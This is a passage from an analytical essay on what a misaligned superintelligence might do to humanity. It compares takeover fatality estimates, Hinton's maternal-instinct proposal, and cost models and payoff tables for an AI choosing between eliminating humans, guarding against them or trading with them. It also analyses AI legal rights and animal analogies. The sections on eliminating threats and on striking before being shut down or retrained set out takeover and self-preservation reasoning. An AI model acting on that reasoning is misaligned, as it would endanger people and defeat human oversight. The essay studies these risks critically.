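John Clark Levin, another writer on AI risk, likes parts of Greenblatt's approach but thinks intermediate outcomes are unlikely. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, a 29% chance that it kills everyone or keeps only a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, and an 8% chance of something in between. These figures include cases where no takeover happens. If one does, Levin expects about 89% of people to die, well above Greenblatt's estimate of half.

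Greenblatt's middle outcomes include an AI that lets billions die as a by-product of industry while the rest live on. Levin doubts this partly because he thinks people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately, and would either stop the AI or lead it to kill them all. For billions to die without such a fight, an AI would need to disarm humanity almost at once without killing it, and then care too little to prevent the deaths that followed. Greenblatt partly avoids this objection by supposing that the AIs already hold effectively all power when the industrial expansion happens, but his scenario then depends on a takeover that is both complete and fairly bloodless.

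Levin also argues that societies withstand harm up to a point and then fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they are full, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. An attack that broke through such defences would meet little further resistance. He compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle would kill half the passengers and spare the rest.

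The comparison with airliners doesn't settle much, because passengers in one cabin suffer nearly the same impact, while people are scattered over a planet. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population, an intermediate result of the kind Levin considers rare. His argument is stronger for an AI that means to kill people, because unlike a plague, it could keep looking for survivors.

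Levin's last reason is that a rogue AI may not be rational. Current systems that defy people often seem confused, or seem to have slipped into a malicious character, and he doubts that a more powerful system would calmly weigh human lives against distant galaxies. If he is right, the fact that sparing people would take few resources protects them less than Christiano thinks.

The 89% also depends on what counts as a takeover. Levin doesn't show the calculation, but (29 + 4) / 37 gives 89% if takeover means the 37% of futures in which more than 1% of people die, and if about half of people die in the middle cases. That average would exclude any takeover that left nearly everyone alive. Greenblatt includes such takeovers, so the two estimates may differ partly because they define takeover differently.

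All of these numbers are judgements. AIs have never taken over, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the 85% or the 29%, and any figure calculated by multiplying such guesses is also a guess. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He and Levin both think the answer should make little difference to what people do now, because humanity would lose control of its future in a takeover even if nobody died.

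### A mother's care for a baby

Christiano hopes that some care might arise by accident, but the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants developers to build in a great deal of it deliberately. Egan (2025) reports in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton proposed this at a conference in Las Vegas that August. Hinton thinks that companies trying to keep AI submissive will fail, because much smarter systems will find ways around any restraint and could control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. He wants to give AI "maternal instincts" instead, saying that a mother with her baby is the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

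Hinton also thinks that an AI that really cared about people would keep caring. If it could rewrite its own code, it could delete its concern for them, but it wouldn't want to, just as a loving mother wouldn't take a pill that made her stop loving her child. He admitted that he didn't know how to build an AI that cares in this way, and he doesn't think current systems do. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that current systems' main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give them, and not people's well-being.

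The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that Hinton's framing was wrong, and that nobody should be asked, or should choose, to give up their dignity. She called for AI that preserves human agency. Her objection is more about control than survival, and the mother-and-baby comparison is weak on that point. A baby controls its mother only in that she comes when it cries. It doesn't decide where the family lives, and a good mother overrules it many times a day. Babies also grow up and run their own lives, which humanity might never do under an AI that stayed far ahead of it. Emmett Shear, who runs an AI alignment company, preferred building cooperative relationships between people and AI.

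Other critics doubt that the instinct can be transferred. TechCentral.ie cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who points out that maternal instincts in humans are tied to chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms, and adds that people use the metaphor because engineers have no satisfying answer to the problem of control. Thagard's point shows that an AI wouldn't acquire care the way a mother does, but it doesn't rule out other ways.

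A commenter on the forum post *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* objects that instincts are easy to hack. A reed warbler, for example, will feed a cuckoo chick several times its size while its own eggs lie dead below the nest, because the chick's gaping mouth and rapid calls trigger the behaviour that normally feeds young warblers. This is another form of Soares's facsimile, since the parent's care is real but goes to something other than its young.

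ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) compares AI to a mother, but also to a tiger cub that a family raises at home and that may devour them once it has grown. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), Hinton himself questioned at a science festival in Tenerife that October whether a protective drive could last in systems able to surpass people and change their own code.

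At least one small technical study has tested the proposal. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reverses the roles, so that a "mother" network raises a "child" network to care for other people before the mother leaves. In the child's simulated world, people become thirsty and need water within two steps of asking for it. The child can bring water or continue a task that earns it a reward. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the child has to replace it first.

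Balogh first proves that indifference is the default. If neither a network's goal nor its inputs depend on what happens to another person, it learns in exactly the same way whichever outcomes count as harmful, so someone has to add concern for that person from outside.

How they add it matters a great deal. Suppose the child multiplies the reward for each action by a score for how acceptable the action is. Bringing water earns a reward of 3 and scores 1, while letting someone go thirsty scores 0.2. Looking one step ahead, the child brings the water as long as its own task is worth less than 15, because 0.2 × 15 is 3. If the task is worth more, the child lets the person go thirsty. A large enough reward can outweigh any score above zero, just as the size of the universe outweighed the eight million stars at which the AI valued humanity. Balogh's solution is a veto. The child may choose only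 among actions that score at least 0.5, or among the least harmful ones if none does, and it uses its own reward only to choose within that set.

With the veto in place, the trained networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. In another 270 episodes, where the child had to choose what to say, it never used a harmful word, even after more training had made its internal representations of harmless and harmful replies more similar. The guarantees hold only for worlds whose relevant features the designer has listed in advance, and the water world needs just 27 kinds of situation. Balogh also didn't measure whether the child was more capable than its mother, which is the case Hinton worries about, and has no general result on whether such a network would keep the veto if it could remove it.

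## Removing a threat, avoiding it or bargaining with it

An agent with no interest in people might still attack them because they could switch it off, change its goals or build another AI to compete with it. Bengio and colleagues note that wiping people out would guarantee they never threatened the agent again. An agent that knew its makers were about to replace it might even act on a plan it thought unlikely to succeed, because waiting would be worse.

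In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares focuses on the threat to a superintelligence from a rival. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be as powerful as the first even though people are not. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring humanity closely enough to stop every attempt, because clever people would be trying to defeat the monitoring.

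Christiano replied that a very powerful AI could guard people using almost no resources. He thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use far less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of people seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion. Another commenter imagined several superintelligent police for every living person, and thought they would use little energy compared with people's own bodies.

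A weaker AI would lack the resources for such a guard and, as Christiano notes, might kill many people to win, or carry out threats to make them back down. So the danger from this motive is greatest when an agent is only moderately stronger than people, and has a real chance of defeating them but can't be sure of being safe from them afterwards. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would make this stage short. But a more decisive advantage would leave the AI with less to fear from anything people built next.

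### The jellyfish comparison

Brennan-Marquez argues that a powerful agent will often find it easier to avoid a threat than to remove it. Jellyfish sting people, and people could nearly eradicate them if they made it a priority. Instead, swimmers move away and divers choose another spot. He imagines a future technology that could kill whole schools of jellyfish with electromagnetic energy. If it could also target only those in a diver's path, he thinks people would probably use it that way.

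Avoidance in his sense can include a good deal of violence, as long as it doesn't escalate. People kill mosquitoes in vast numbers without endangering mosquitoes as a whole. He expects attempts at destruction to become harder as they go on, because the survivors adapt and fight back. Greater capability would make both elimination and avoidance easier, so he concludes that we can't predict from capability alone which an agent would choose.

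An agent has to eliminate a threat only once. If it avoids or guards against the threat instead, it must keep up its precautions every year, and each year they might fail. Jellyfish are an easy case for avoidance because a failure means a sting, and jellyfish will never build anything more dangerous than themselves. People chose to eliminate smallpox. The final campaign, from 1967 to 1980, cost about $300 million and ended the need to spend more than that every year on vaccination, quarantine and treatment.

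Suppose, as a made-up example, that an agent is choosing between eliminating people and guarding against them. Attacking them would use 5,000 units of its resources. There is also a 5% chance that people would do 100,000 units of damage before they lost, which adds an expected loss of 5,000, for a total of 10,000. Guarding against them would use 50 units a year, with a 0.1% chance each year that they get past the guards and do 100,000 units of damage, for an expected total of 150 a year. If the agent gives each year 1% less weight than the year before, losing 150 units a year forever is equivalent to losing 15,000 now, which is more than the expected loss from elimination.

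| Change to the example | Elimination | Guarding | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 15,000 | Elimination |
| Every cost and risk falls to a tenth | 1,000 | 1,500 | Elimination |
| Guards fail a tenth as often | 10,000 | 6,000 | Guarding |
| People are three times as likely to do serious damage if attacked | 20,000 | 15,000 | Guarding |
| The agent gives each year 2% less weight than the last | 10,000 | 7,500 | Guarding |
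| People stop being a threat after 20 years | 10,000 | 2,700 | Guarding |

The second row supports Brennan-Marquez's point that greater capability need not change the agent's choice, but here the choice is to eliminate people. The advantage of eliminating them does shrink, from 5,000 units to 500. If the agent valued people's survival or their work at 1,000 units, it would still attack in the first row but not in the second. This is why Christiano thinks an AI's small preferences matter so much once it is very powerful.

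A patient agent would lose little by delaying its expansion to keep the Earth habitable. But if people threatened it, patience would also give it more reason to remove them, because it would care more about the effort of guarding against them for centuries. That effort matters less if the threat is temporary, for example because the agent will soon have spread too widely for anyone on Earth to harm it.

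### Carnivores that kill their rivals

Many carnivores kill competitors. *Interspecific Killing among Mammalian Carnivores* (Palomares and Caro, 1999) reports 97 pairs of species in which one had killed the other, with 27 species as killers and 54 as victims. Of the 21 killer species with information on what happened to the body, ten always ate at least part of it, eight sometimes did and three never did, so food can't be the only reason for these killings.

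In one Tanzanian population, lions, spotted hyenas and leopards caused 68% of deaths among young cheetahs. Prugh and Sivy (2020), in *Enemies with benefits*, combined data on 1,581 animals from many studies and found that large carnivores caused a third of deaths among smaller ones.

*Interspecific killing of wolverines by one wolf pack* describes a pack in Alaska that killed three wolverines wearing tracking collars and left the carcasses mostly uneaten. Competition for food probably motivates some such killings. *Lethal interactions among forest‐grouse predators are numerous, motivated by hunger and carcasses* cites a North American report of cougars that ate four coyotes they had killed away from any carcass, but did not eat one they had killed near a carcass. An uneaten body doesn't prove that the killer was removing a rival, though. In Belarus, predators left 51 of 54 dead weasels uneaten,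 perhaps because they had pounced on a sound in the grass and then found that the weasel tasted bad.

Biologists often regard predators killing other predators as a way of reducing future competition, according to *Predator becomes prey*, a report on martial eagles that kill lion cubs in Kenya. Natural selection can favour lions that attack cheetahs even if the lions don't foresee that this will leave them more prey.

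Prugh and Sivy note that earlier reviews found killing between carnivore species to be most common when the two differed moderately in size. Carnivores of similar size are presumably dangerous to attack, and carnivores of very different sizes usually eat different food. This resembles Christiano's claim that a moderately stronger AI is the most dangerous, but the reasons differ. A very powerful AI might still want the same resources people do, and would spare people only because they couldn't hurt it.

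Weaker carnivores survive largely by keeping away from stronger ones. Palomares and Caro report that red foxes live around the edges of coyote ranges, and coyotes live in the gaps between wolf packs. In South Africa's Kruger National Park, lions hunt mainly at night and cheetahs around midday, although few studies have found such a clear separation in time. Weaker carnivores can also band together, as when three coyotes mobbed a cougar and chased it off. But avoidance has drawbacks. Female cheetahs that were seen more often with lions nearby had lower lifetime reproductive success.

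Avoidance also requires somewhere to go. Red foxes can wipe out arctic foxes on islands or at the limits of their range. Avoidance is harder, too, when there are more enemies. Prugh and Sivy found that large carnivores killed 10.6% of smaller ones where there were two large species and 25.5% where there were three. A fox that avoids wolves may run into a cougar, and people trying to avoid several AI agents could have the same problem.

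Smaller carnivores also get about 30% of their diet by scavenging the carcasses of hoofed animals, and Prugh and Sivy suggest that these carcasses may lure them to places where larger carnivores kill them. People who lived on the surplus of an AI economy would likewise find it hard to avoid the AI.

The carnivore evidence shows that killing rivals is common but that the weaker species usually survives. Lions kill the cheetahs they come across but don't search for the rest. A lion that did would bear all the effort, while every other lion shared the benefit. A single AI agent would keep the whole benefit. It would also have more reason to pursue survivors, because a few people in hiding with enough computers might build a rival AI, whereas a few surviving cheetahs pose no similar threat to lions.

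### Agreements and the balance of power

Unlike cheetahs and lions, people and AI agents could negotiate. Bengio and colleagues think deals generally need a balance of power in which neither side can be sure of winning a conflict. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each knows it could be destroyed if it attacked. If one found a way to destroy the other with high certainty, that reason for peace would disappear.

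In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein show why both sides can do better by making a deal than by going to war. They suppose that war would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side then expects to get 40% by fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40%.

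By the same arithmetic, an AI that was certain to win could still gain from a deal. If war would destroy 20% of resources, the AI would get 80% by fighting, so it would do better to let people keep any share under 20%. Bengio and colleagues therefore somewhat overstate the need for uncertainty. But people could keep at most the share that war would destroy, and that share could be close to zero if the AI developed a weapon that killed people and left almost everything else intact.

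A bigger problem is making a deal last. Suppose people and AI are evenly matched today and agree to split everything equally, but both expect the AI to be far stronger in ten years, when it could demand nearly everything. People would expect to get 40% by fighting now, so they might strike first, and an AI that expected this would have a reason to strike before them. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, a term scholars of war use when a declining power attacks a rising one before it becomes too strong.

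### A prisoner's dilemma between people and AI

Salib and Goldstein think current law makes such a conflict likely. An AI system is the property of the company that made it, so the company may shut it down, retrain it or replace it at any time. They argue that a company would want to do so even if the misalignment were mild, since a system that shares 80% of its owner's goals is worth much more than one that shares 40%. Threatening the AI with punishment would deter it very little because it already expects to lose everything.

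One model of the situation is a game in which people and an AI each either attack or ignore the other. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. The payoffs are only illustrative, and higher numbers are better.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

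If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. People face the same payoffs, so attacking is better for each side whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

An obvious remedy is to give AI systems a right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein model this as a payoff transfer of 1,500 from people to an AI that obeys them, which leaves people with 3,500 and the AI with 1,500. The AI now does better by obeying than by fighting, and people do better by exploiting the AI than by leaving it alone.

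That peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would need more than 3,000 to go on exploiting it, and there would be only 3,999 to share. People could also gain by withdrawing the right later, so the AI would have little reason to trust it. In the model, people would even endanger themselves by becoming kinder, because if they left the AI alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking.

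### Many small contracts

Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract not to go to war would be useless because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and either side could sue if the other didn't deliver.

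In the model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep bargaining as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 bargains, each has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Each side then has a selfish reason to keep the peace, provided that people still have something to offer.

This calculation gives the thousandth bargain as much weight as the first. If each bargain counts for less than the one before, trade can beat attack only when the discount is below 0.06% per bargain. At 0.1%, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later bargains would generally just mean that more of them were needed, which is true only below that threshold. A risk that trade will end has the same effect as a discount, so an AI that expected to stop needing people soon would have much less reason not to attack.

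The model also sets the total payoff at 5,000 for an AI that attacks after years of trading, as if the AI lost everything it had earned. A real AI could keep those earnings and use them to prepare. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI could use its rights to become powerful enough to attack safely. They suggest making the rights conditional on the AI not increasing its ability to harm people, which would work only while courts could still enforce the condition.

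Even if trade is worth more than attack, peace depends on each side trusting the other not to attack. The game is now what game theorists call an assurance game or stag hunt, with two stable outcomes, one in which both sides trade and one in which both attack. Suppose long-term trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, and being attacked while it trades leaves it with nothing. With the other payoffs unchanged, it should trade if it thinks the chance that people will attack is below 50%. If trade is worth only 5,100, the threshold falls to about 9%.

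*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. Peace is possible as long as the AI would lose by confronting people who trusted it, but if it would gain, conflict is the only stable outcome. Fear of an imminent human attack can also make confrontation more attractive to the AI.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) doubts that today's AI development meets the conditions for trust. Even developers can't read an AI's goals, the AI has no reason to believe people are looking after its interests, and it has no way of dealing with people who break their word. Legal rights might help with the last two problems, but they wouldn't make an AI's goals easier to read.

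*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes stronger property rights, under which an AI would own its weights (the learned numbers that define it) and the computing power it needs to exist, and nobody could take them away. It argues that AI agents would value a contract guaranteeing these rights partly because it would protect them from one another. This need for protection is a better reason for peace than gratitude, but it would keep people safe only if the agents couldn't agree on a contract that excluded people.

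Salib and Goldstein limit their claims to AI of moderate power. If the first candidates for rights are strong enough to overpower humanity reliably, they write, "We are dead either way." Their model shows only that such an AI would have no strategic reason to cooperate. By Christiano's argument, it would also have almost no strategic reason to kill people, so whether it killed them would depend on its other preferences.

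### Would a rational AI settle?

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a start-up that makes training environments for AI systems, thinks a misaligned AI would be more likely to negotiate a settlement than to go to war. War usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would. He argues that rational parties fight mainly when they misjudge each other's strength, can't commit to a deal or want something they can't divide, and he sees no good reason to expect any of these between people and AI. He still puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5% if transformative AI arrives this century.

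Others who expect peace argue that AIs could become far richer than people by selling their work, and would have little need to rob them. Stealing from people would also weaken the property rights that protect AIs from one another. Societies today don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would wonder whether they were next. The argument about property rights is weaker if AIs can draw a clear line between themselves and people. Colonial settlers often respected one another's property while taking land from the people who already lived there.

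According to a published reply to Barnett, a settlement may be likely, but it would probably be a poor one for people. A rational AI would never concede more than it would lose by exterminating people, and in the reply's view this is probably far less than people need. Housing everyone at the density of Bangladesh would take about 5% of the world's land, and farming now uses about a third. Spreading a deadly disease or destroying food supplies might take far fewer resources. People could threaten to destroy things the AI wanted, but even all the world's nuclear weapons might not do enough damage to an AI with equipment in many places.

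The reply also argues that resources on Earth matter most to an AI at the start, when they determine how fast it can grow. That is a serious consideration for an AI racing against others. But an AI with no rivals would lose very little of the reachable universe by waiting, so it could leave people far more than they could force it to concede.

Barnett's argument is stronger on misjudged strength and indivisible goods than on commitment. An AI could demonstrate what it can do, though a convincing demonstration might do a lot of harm or reveal its plans. It could also share most resources. But if its power keeps growing, it has less to lose each year by breaking the agreement. One proposal in the reply is a dead man's switch that would destroy valuable resources if the AI attacked. This would hold the AI to the agreement only if the switch kept working even after the AI had years to find and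 disable it.

Humanity is also many separate parties rather than a single rational one. A government might honour a settlement with the AI while a company in another country secretly trained a rival AI. The first AI would then have to decide whether this was one company's breach or evidence that no agreement with people could protect it.

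## Usefulness: trade, domestication and exploitation

The small contracts that Salib and Goldstein propose would prevent conflict only while people had something to sell. Sceptics doubt that a much more capable agent would want anything people could offer, and they often point out that humans don't trade with ants. In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2023) took the comparison literally and worked out what ants might be worth to humans.

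### Why nobody hires ants

An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a colony of a million needs about 2 kilograms a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar. Grace raises this to $5 because the ants might need extra pay to give up foraging. She estimates how much work they could do from a colony of meat ants that strips a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, in about three weeks. That is about 70 grams a day, probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. The colony could therefore clean the floor for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner in the United States costs around $35 an hour. Ants would have a bigger advantage inside pipes or on the outside of skyscrapers.

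Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. People can't tell ants what work they want done or offer them something in return, and ants may lack the concepts and memory to keep a promise. If ants could understand even one bargain, such as staying out of the house in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. AI can talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't apply to trade between them.

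But ants lack the intelligence to trade with people, as well as the language. To clean a cafeteria, they would have to stay off the plates and leave before the customers arrived, and only a far more intelligent animal could follow those instructions. People might be just as unable to follow what a very advanced AI wanted from them. Grace replies that a useful bargain needs only a few shared concepts. That is true of simple jobs, but machines can take over those jobs most easily.

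A species can be useful to people without being able to bargain. People use ants, for example, where no instructions are needed. Grace mentions that farmers have used them against crop pests since about AD 400. The ants hunt as they would anyway, and the farmer gains from having them in the right trees.

Trade requires more than a shared language. The weaker side must also be able to refuse, and the stronger side must find trading easier than using force. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, but still forced them to work. A sheepdog understands its orders and gets fed, but it can't turn down the work or look for a better farm.

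Grace concedes that ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything that people can. People would then have less to offer AI than ants could offer people if ants and people could talk. She expects people to keep some niche uses for a while, because an AI could become very powerful before it became better at every task. She adds that even an unskilled creature can be worth paying to get out of the way. But nobody would pay more than it would cost to remove the creature by force, which might be very little for a powerful AI.

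### Comparative advantage

Even if AI were better than people at everything, both sides could gain from trade. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Suppose a person can make 1 unit of food or 1 tool in an hour, and an AI can make 100 units of food or 1,000 tools. The AI gives up ten tools for every unit of food it makes, while the person gives up only one. Both therefore gain if they trade a unit of food for any number of tools between one and ten.

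Suppose a person trades the food they grow in an hour for five tools. They could have made only one tool in that time. The AI spends 18 seconds making the five tools instead of 36 seconds growing the food, so it saves 18 seconds.

That is a small return on an hour of someone's work, and dealing with people also takes time. If the AI spends more than 18 seconds explaining the job and checking the food, it would do better to grow the food itself. If it offers fewer tools for the food, it can spend longer on these chores. The person should accept anything above one tool, which takes the AI 3.6 seconds to make, so a deal is possible as long as the chores take less than 32.4 seconds. If the AI became ten times faster at making both goods, this limit would fall to 3.24 seconds, although the AI might do the chores faster too.

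The theorem guarantees that a person can do at least as well by trading as by working alone, but not that they will earn enough to live on. An AI will pay no more for an hour of the person's work than the value of the 36 seconds of its own time that the work saves. If chips are scarce and the AI has more valuable things to do, that might be a good wage. But if anyone can run another copy of the AI, the wage will be at most the cost of running a copy for 36 seconds.

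Suppose that the AI and its machines draw 20 kilowatts and do an hour of human work in 36 seconds. They use 0.2 kilowatt-hours in that time, so an eight-hour day of human work is worth at most 1.6 kilowatt-hours to the AI. A human body running on 100 watts uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. The day's work is therefore worth less than the energy in the worker's food, and growing that food takes far more energy than it contains, mostly as sunlight.

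The theorem assumes that everyone keeps their land and energy whether or not they trade. Someone who owns a field could ignore the AI and eat what they grew, but a tenant farmer could lose the land. If a tenant grows eight units of food a day and needs six to live, they can pay at most two in rent, and an AI that could get more than that out of the field would outbid them. The field's owner could live on the rent the AI paid. Whether people eat or starve in a rich AI economy could therefore depend more on what they own than on how well they work.

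The AI might also seize the field. Trading with the person for eight hours a day saves it 144 seconds, enough time to make 40 tools. If having the field would let it make 50 more tools a day, it would gain more by seizing the field, unless the owner or the courts could impose losses large enough to deter it. The theorem compares trade with being left alone, so it doesn't show that trade is better for the AI than robbery. European colonists in North America bought furs and deerskins from Native Americans for generations and also took most of their land.

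### What happened to horses

American farmers replaced most of their horses and mules with cars, trucks and tractors once the machines could do the same work at a lower cost. Farms had about 25 million of these animals in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. A horse could pull as much in 1960 as in 1920, but it ate every day, whether or not it had work to do, and at one time about a quarter of the country's cropland grew feed for horses and mules. Once farmers had tractors, they had better uses for that land. They sent many of the animals to slaughter and bred few replacements.

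In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares answers the objection that people haven't killed all the cows. He says one big reason cows survive is that nobody can yet turn their material into something more useful than a cow, and he thinks their numbers may collapse if laboratories learn to grow meat well. Similarly, he expects a sufficiently capable AI to take people apart once it can rearrange their atoms into "an even better trading partner", or into a drone that doesn't require payment.

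The argument from comparative advantage takes both trading partners as given, which is a serious problem if an AI can build new partners. Such an AI will consider what else it could do with the resources that people use. The atoms in a human body are common and would hardly be worth collecting, but the land and energy that keep a person alive are worth much more. If people stopped being useful, they would therefore be more likely to lose the resources they live on, as horses did when their owners stopped supporting them, than to be used as raw material.

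The United States now has six or seven million horses, most of them kept for riding, racing and company. Soares points out that the horses that outlived their economic use survived because some people like having them around, so people who were no longer economically useful would need an AI that cared about them.

The comparison with horses is too gloomy in one respect, because a fall in wages wouldn't reduce the human population the way tractors reduced the number of horses, as long as people kept their property and their freedom. Unlike horses, people own land, houses and shares, including shares in AI companies, and many already live on pensions and investments without paid work. They also decide for themselves whether to have children, while the number of foals was decided by the horses' owners. However, an agent that had taken over could take away people's property and their freedom.

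### Bees, cats and geladas

Brennan-Marquez, who compared people to plankton and jellyfish, also gives examples of stronger species looking after weaker ones. He imagines bees in 10,000 BC worrying about what humans might do to them. They would have overlooked pollination, which now gives people a reason to keep bees alive and protect them from other threats. He thinks an AI might likewise find people worth keeping, or might look after them in case they become useful later.

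Some of these arrangements would resemble domestication, but Brennan-Marquez argues that this would not have to be a catastrophe. He gives the example of Bengal cats, which no longer have to spend energy looking for food.

Bees are a less comforting example than he suggests. Beekeepers house their bees, treat their diseases and drive the hives to orchards that need pollinating. They also take the honey, often replacing it with sugar syrup, and kill queens that perform poorly. This care goes mainly to honeybees and a few other managed species. Thousands of wild bee species get very little, although many also pollinate crops. An AI that needed some people might similarly look after only those people.

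Domestication can also make it hard for the weaker side to leave. Grace lists farming among the things ants can do, and leafcutter ants farm a fungus that grows only in their colonies. Their ancestors domesticated it about 15 million years ago. The ants bring it leaves and stop collecting any kind that harms it. The fungus no longer produces spores, so it has lost a means of spreading without the ants. A honeybee swarm, by contrast, can still leave a beekeeper's hive and move into a hollow tree. After a few generations of relying on AI for everything, people might struggle to live without it, more like the fungus than the bees.

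Cats are probably the best case for domestication. Many are well fed, safe and free to sleep most of the day. Their owners still decide what they eat, whether they breed and when a vet should put them down. Because buyers like the look, breeders have also given some cats and dogs such flat faces that they struggle to breathe. An AI that kept people as pets might similarly change them to suit its own taste.

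Brennan-Marquez gives the surprising example of geladas, grass-eating monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands that let Ethiopian wolves wander close to their young. He explains this as a mutualism in which the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents, so the wolves have learned to leave the young alone.

The field study supports only the claim that the wolves benefit, not that the geladas do. Venkataraman, Kerby and colleagues (2015), in *Solitary Ethiopian wolves increase predation success on rodents*, report that wolves caught a rodent in 67% of their attempts among geladas and 25% when alone. The wolves didn't catch more rodents per hour among geladas, so the main benefit may have been less wasted effort. These figures come from 85 attempts, probably by no more than ten wolves.

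The study found "no discernible cost or benefit" for the geladas apart from the minor effort of keeping watch. It describes the relation as commensal or weakly parasitic, which rules out mutualism. The New Scientist article that Brennan-Marquez cites, excerpted in the MetaFilter post *Not quite bears discovering fire, but getting closer* (2015), also says that geladas don't seem to gain anything, because the wolves are unlikely to deter leopards or feral dogs.

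The wolves do show restraint, however. In more than eight years, researchers at the site recorded only one attempt by a wolf to take a young gelada. Dozens of geladas, mostly adult males, mobbed the wolf until it dropped the youngster unharmed and ran. A male gelada weighs about 19 kilograms, as much as the largest Ethiopian wolves, so a wolf that attacks risks injury. It also loses the chance to hunt rodents among the herd. Geladas moved an average of 4 metres away from wolves but 323 metres away from the more dangerous domestic dogs, which killed three geladas in ten encounters.

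Geladas are safe from the wolves because they are useful and can fight back. People may be in a similar position with AI for some time, since they supply its chips and power and could stop. But a wolf and a troop of geladas are fairly evenly matched, so the example is little reassurance about an agent that people couldn't hurt.

### Livestock

Pets make up a small share of domesticated animals by weight. According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), cattle account for 38% of the total weight of the world's mammals, dogs for about 2%, and cats for much less than 1%.

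Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated that livestock contain about 100 million tonnes of carbon, humans 60 million and all wild mammals 7 million. Later estimates used by Our World in Data give similar proportions. Livestock and pets make up 59% of mammal weight, humans 36% and wild mammals 5%. Researchers have population reports for only about 6% of wild land mammal species and have to model the rest, but a better count would probably change the wild share by only a few percentage points. Poultry also outweigh wild birds, though the margin is very uncertain.

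*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as people and their domesticated mammals combined. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, and the total weight of wild mammals has more than halved.

Being useful to people has been a great success for cattle in the ecological sense of survival and reproduction. Their wild ancestor, the aurochs, went extinct in 1627, when the last known one died in Poland.

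Individual farm animals, however, live short lives on average. Sentience Institute estimates that farms hold about 31 billion land animals at any time and that 74% of them are in factory farms, though it warns that the data are poor. According to Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare*, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Dividing 31 billion by 80 billion gives an average life of less than five months. Most of these animals are chickens, which can live for several years.

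Conditions are often harsh during these short lives. Our World in Data (2024) describes farms that take calves from their mothers shortly after birth and cut off piglets' tails without anaesthetic. Chickens gain weight so quickly that by six weeks old many can't stand for long and spend most of the day lying down. Our World in Data cites an estimate that 99% of livestock in the United States were in factory farms in 2022.

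The conditions that harm farmed animals can also make them more numerous. Suppose a farmer can keep 10,000 chickens in a shed and make $2 from each, or crowd in 20,000 and make $1.20 from each. Crowding harms every bird and lowers the profit on each, but it raises the total from $20,000 to $24,000. The farmer has a reason to look after the birds only as far as this raises the total profit. Butler was therefore right that people's dependence on livestock would keep the animals numerous, but wrong to expect that it would also lead people to treat them well.

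Some farm animals live better than this, largely because people care about them. The European Union banned the smallest kind of cage for laying hens from 2012, after long campaigns against it. The hens were useful both before and after the ban, so their usefulness can't explain the improvement.

In Metacast's *Godfather of AI*, a transcript of a podcast interview from June 2025, Geoffrey Hinton warns that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you're not the apex intelligence should "ask a chicken". But low intelligence is only part of a chicken's problem. Sparrows aren't the apex intelligence either, and people don't farm them. Chickens live as they do because people want their meat and eggs, can produce them cheaply by treating the birds badly, and face no resistance from the birds.

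### When an agent would exploit people

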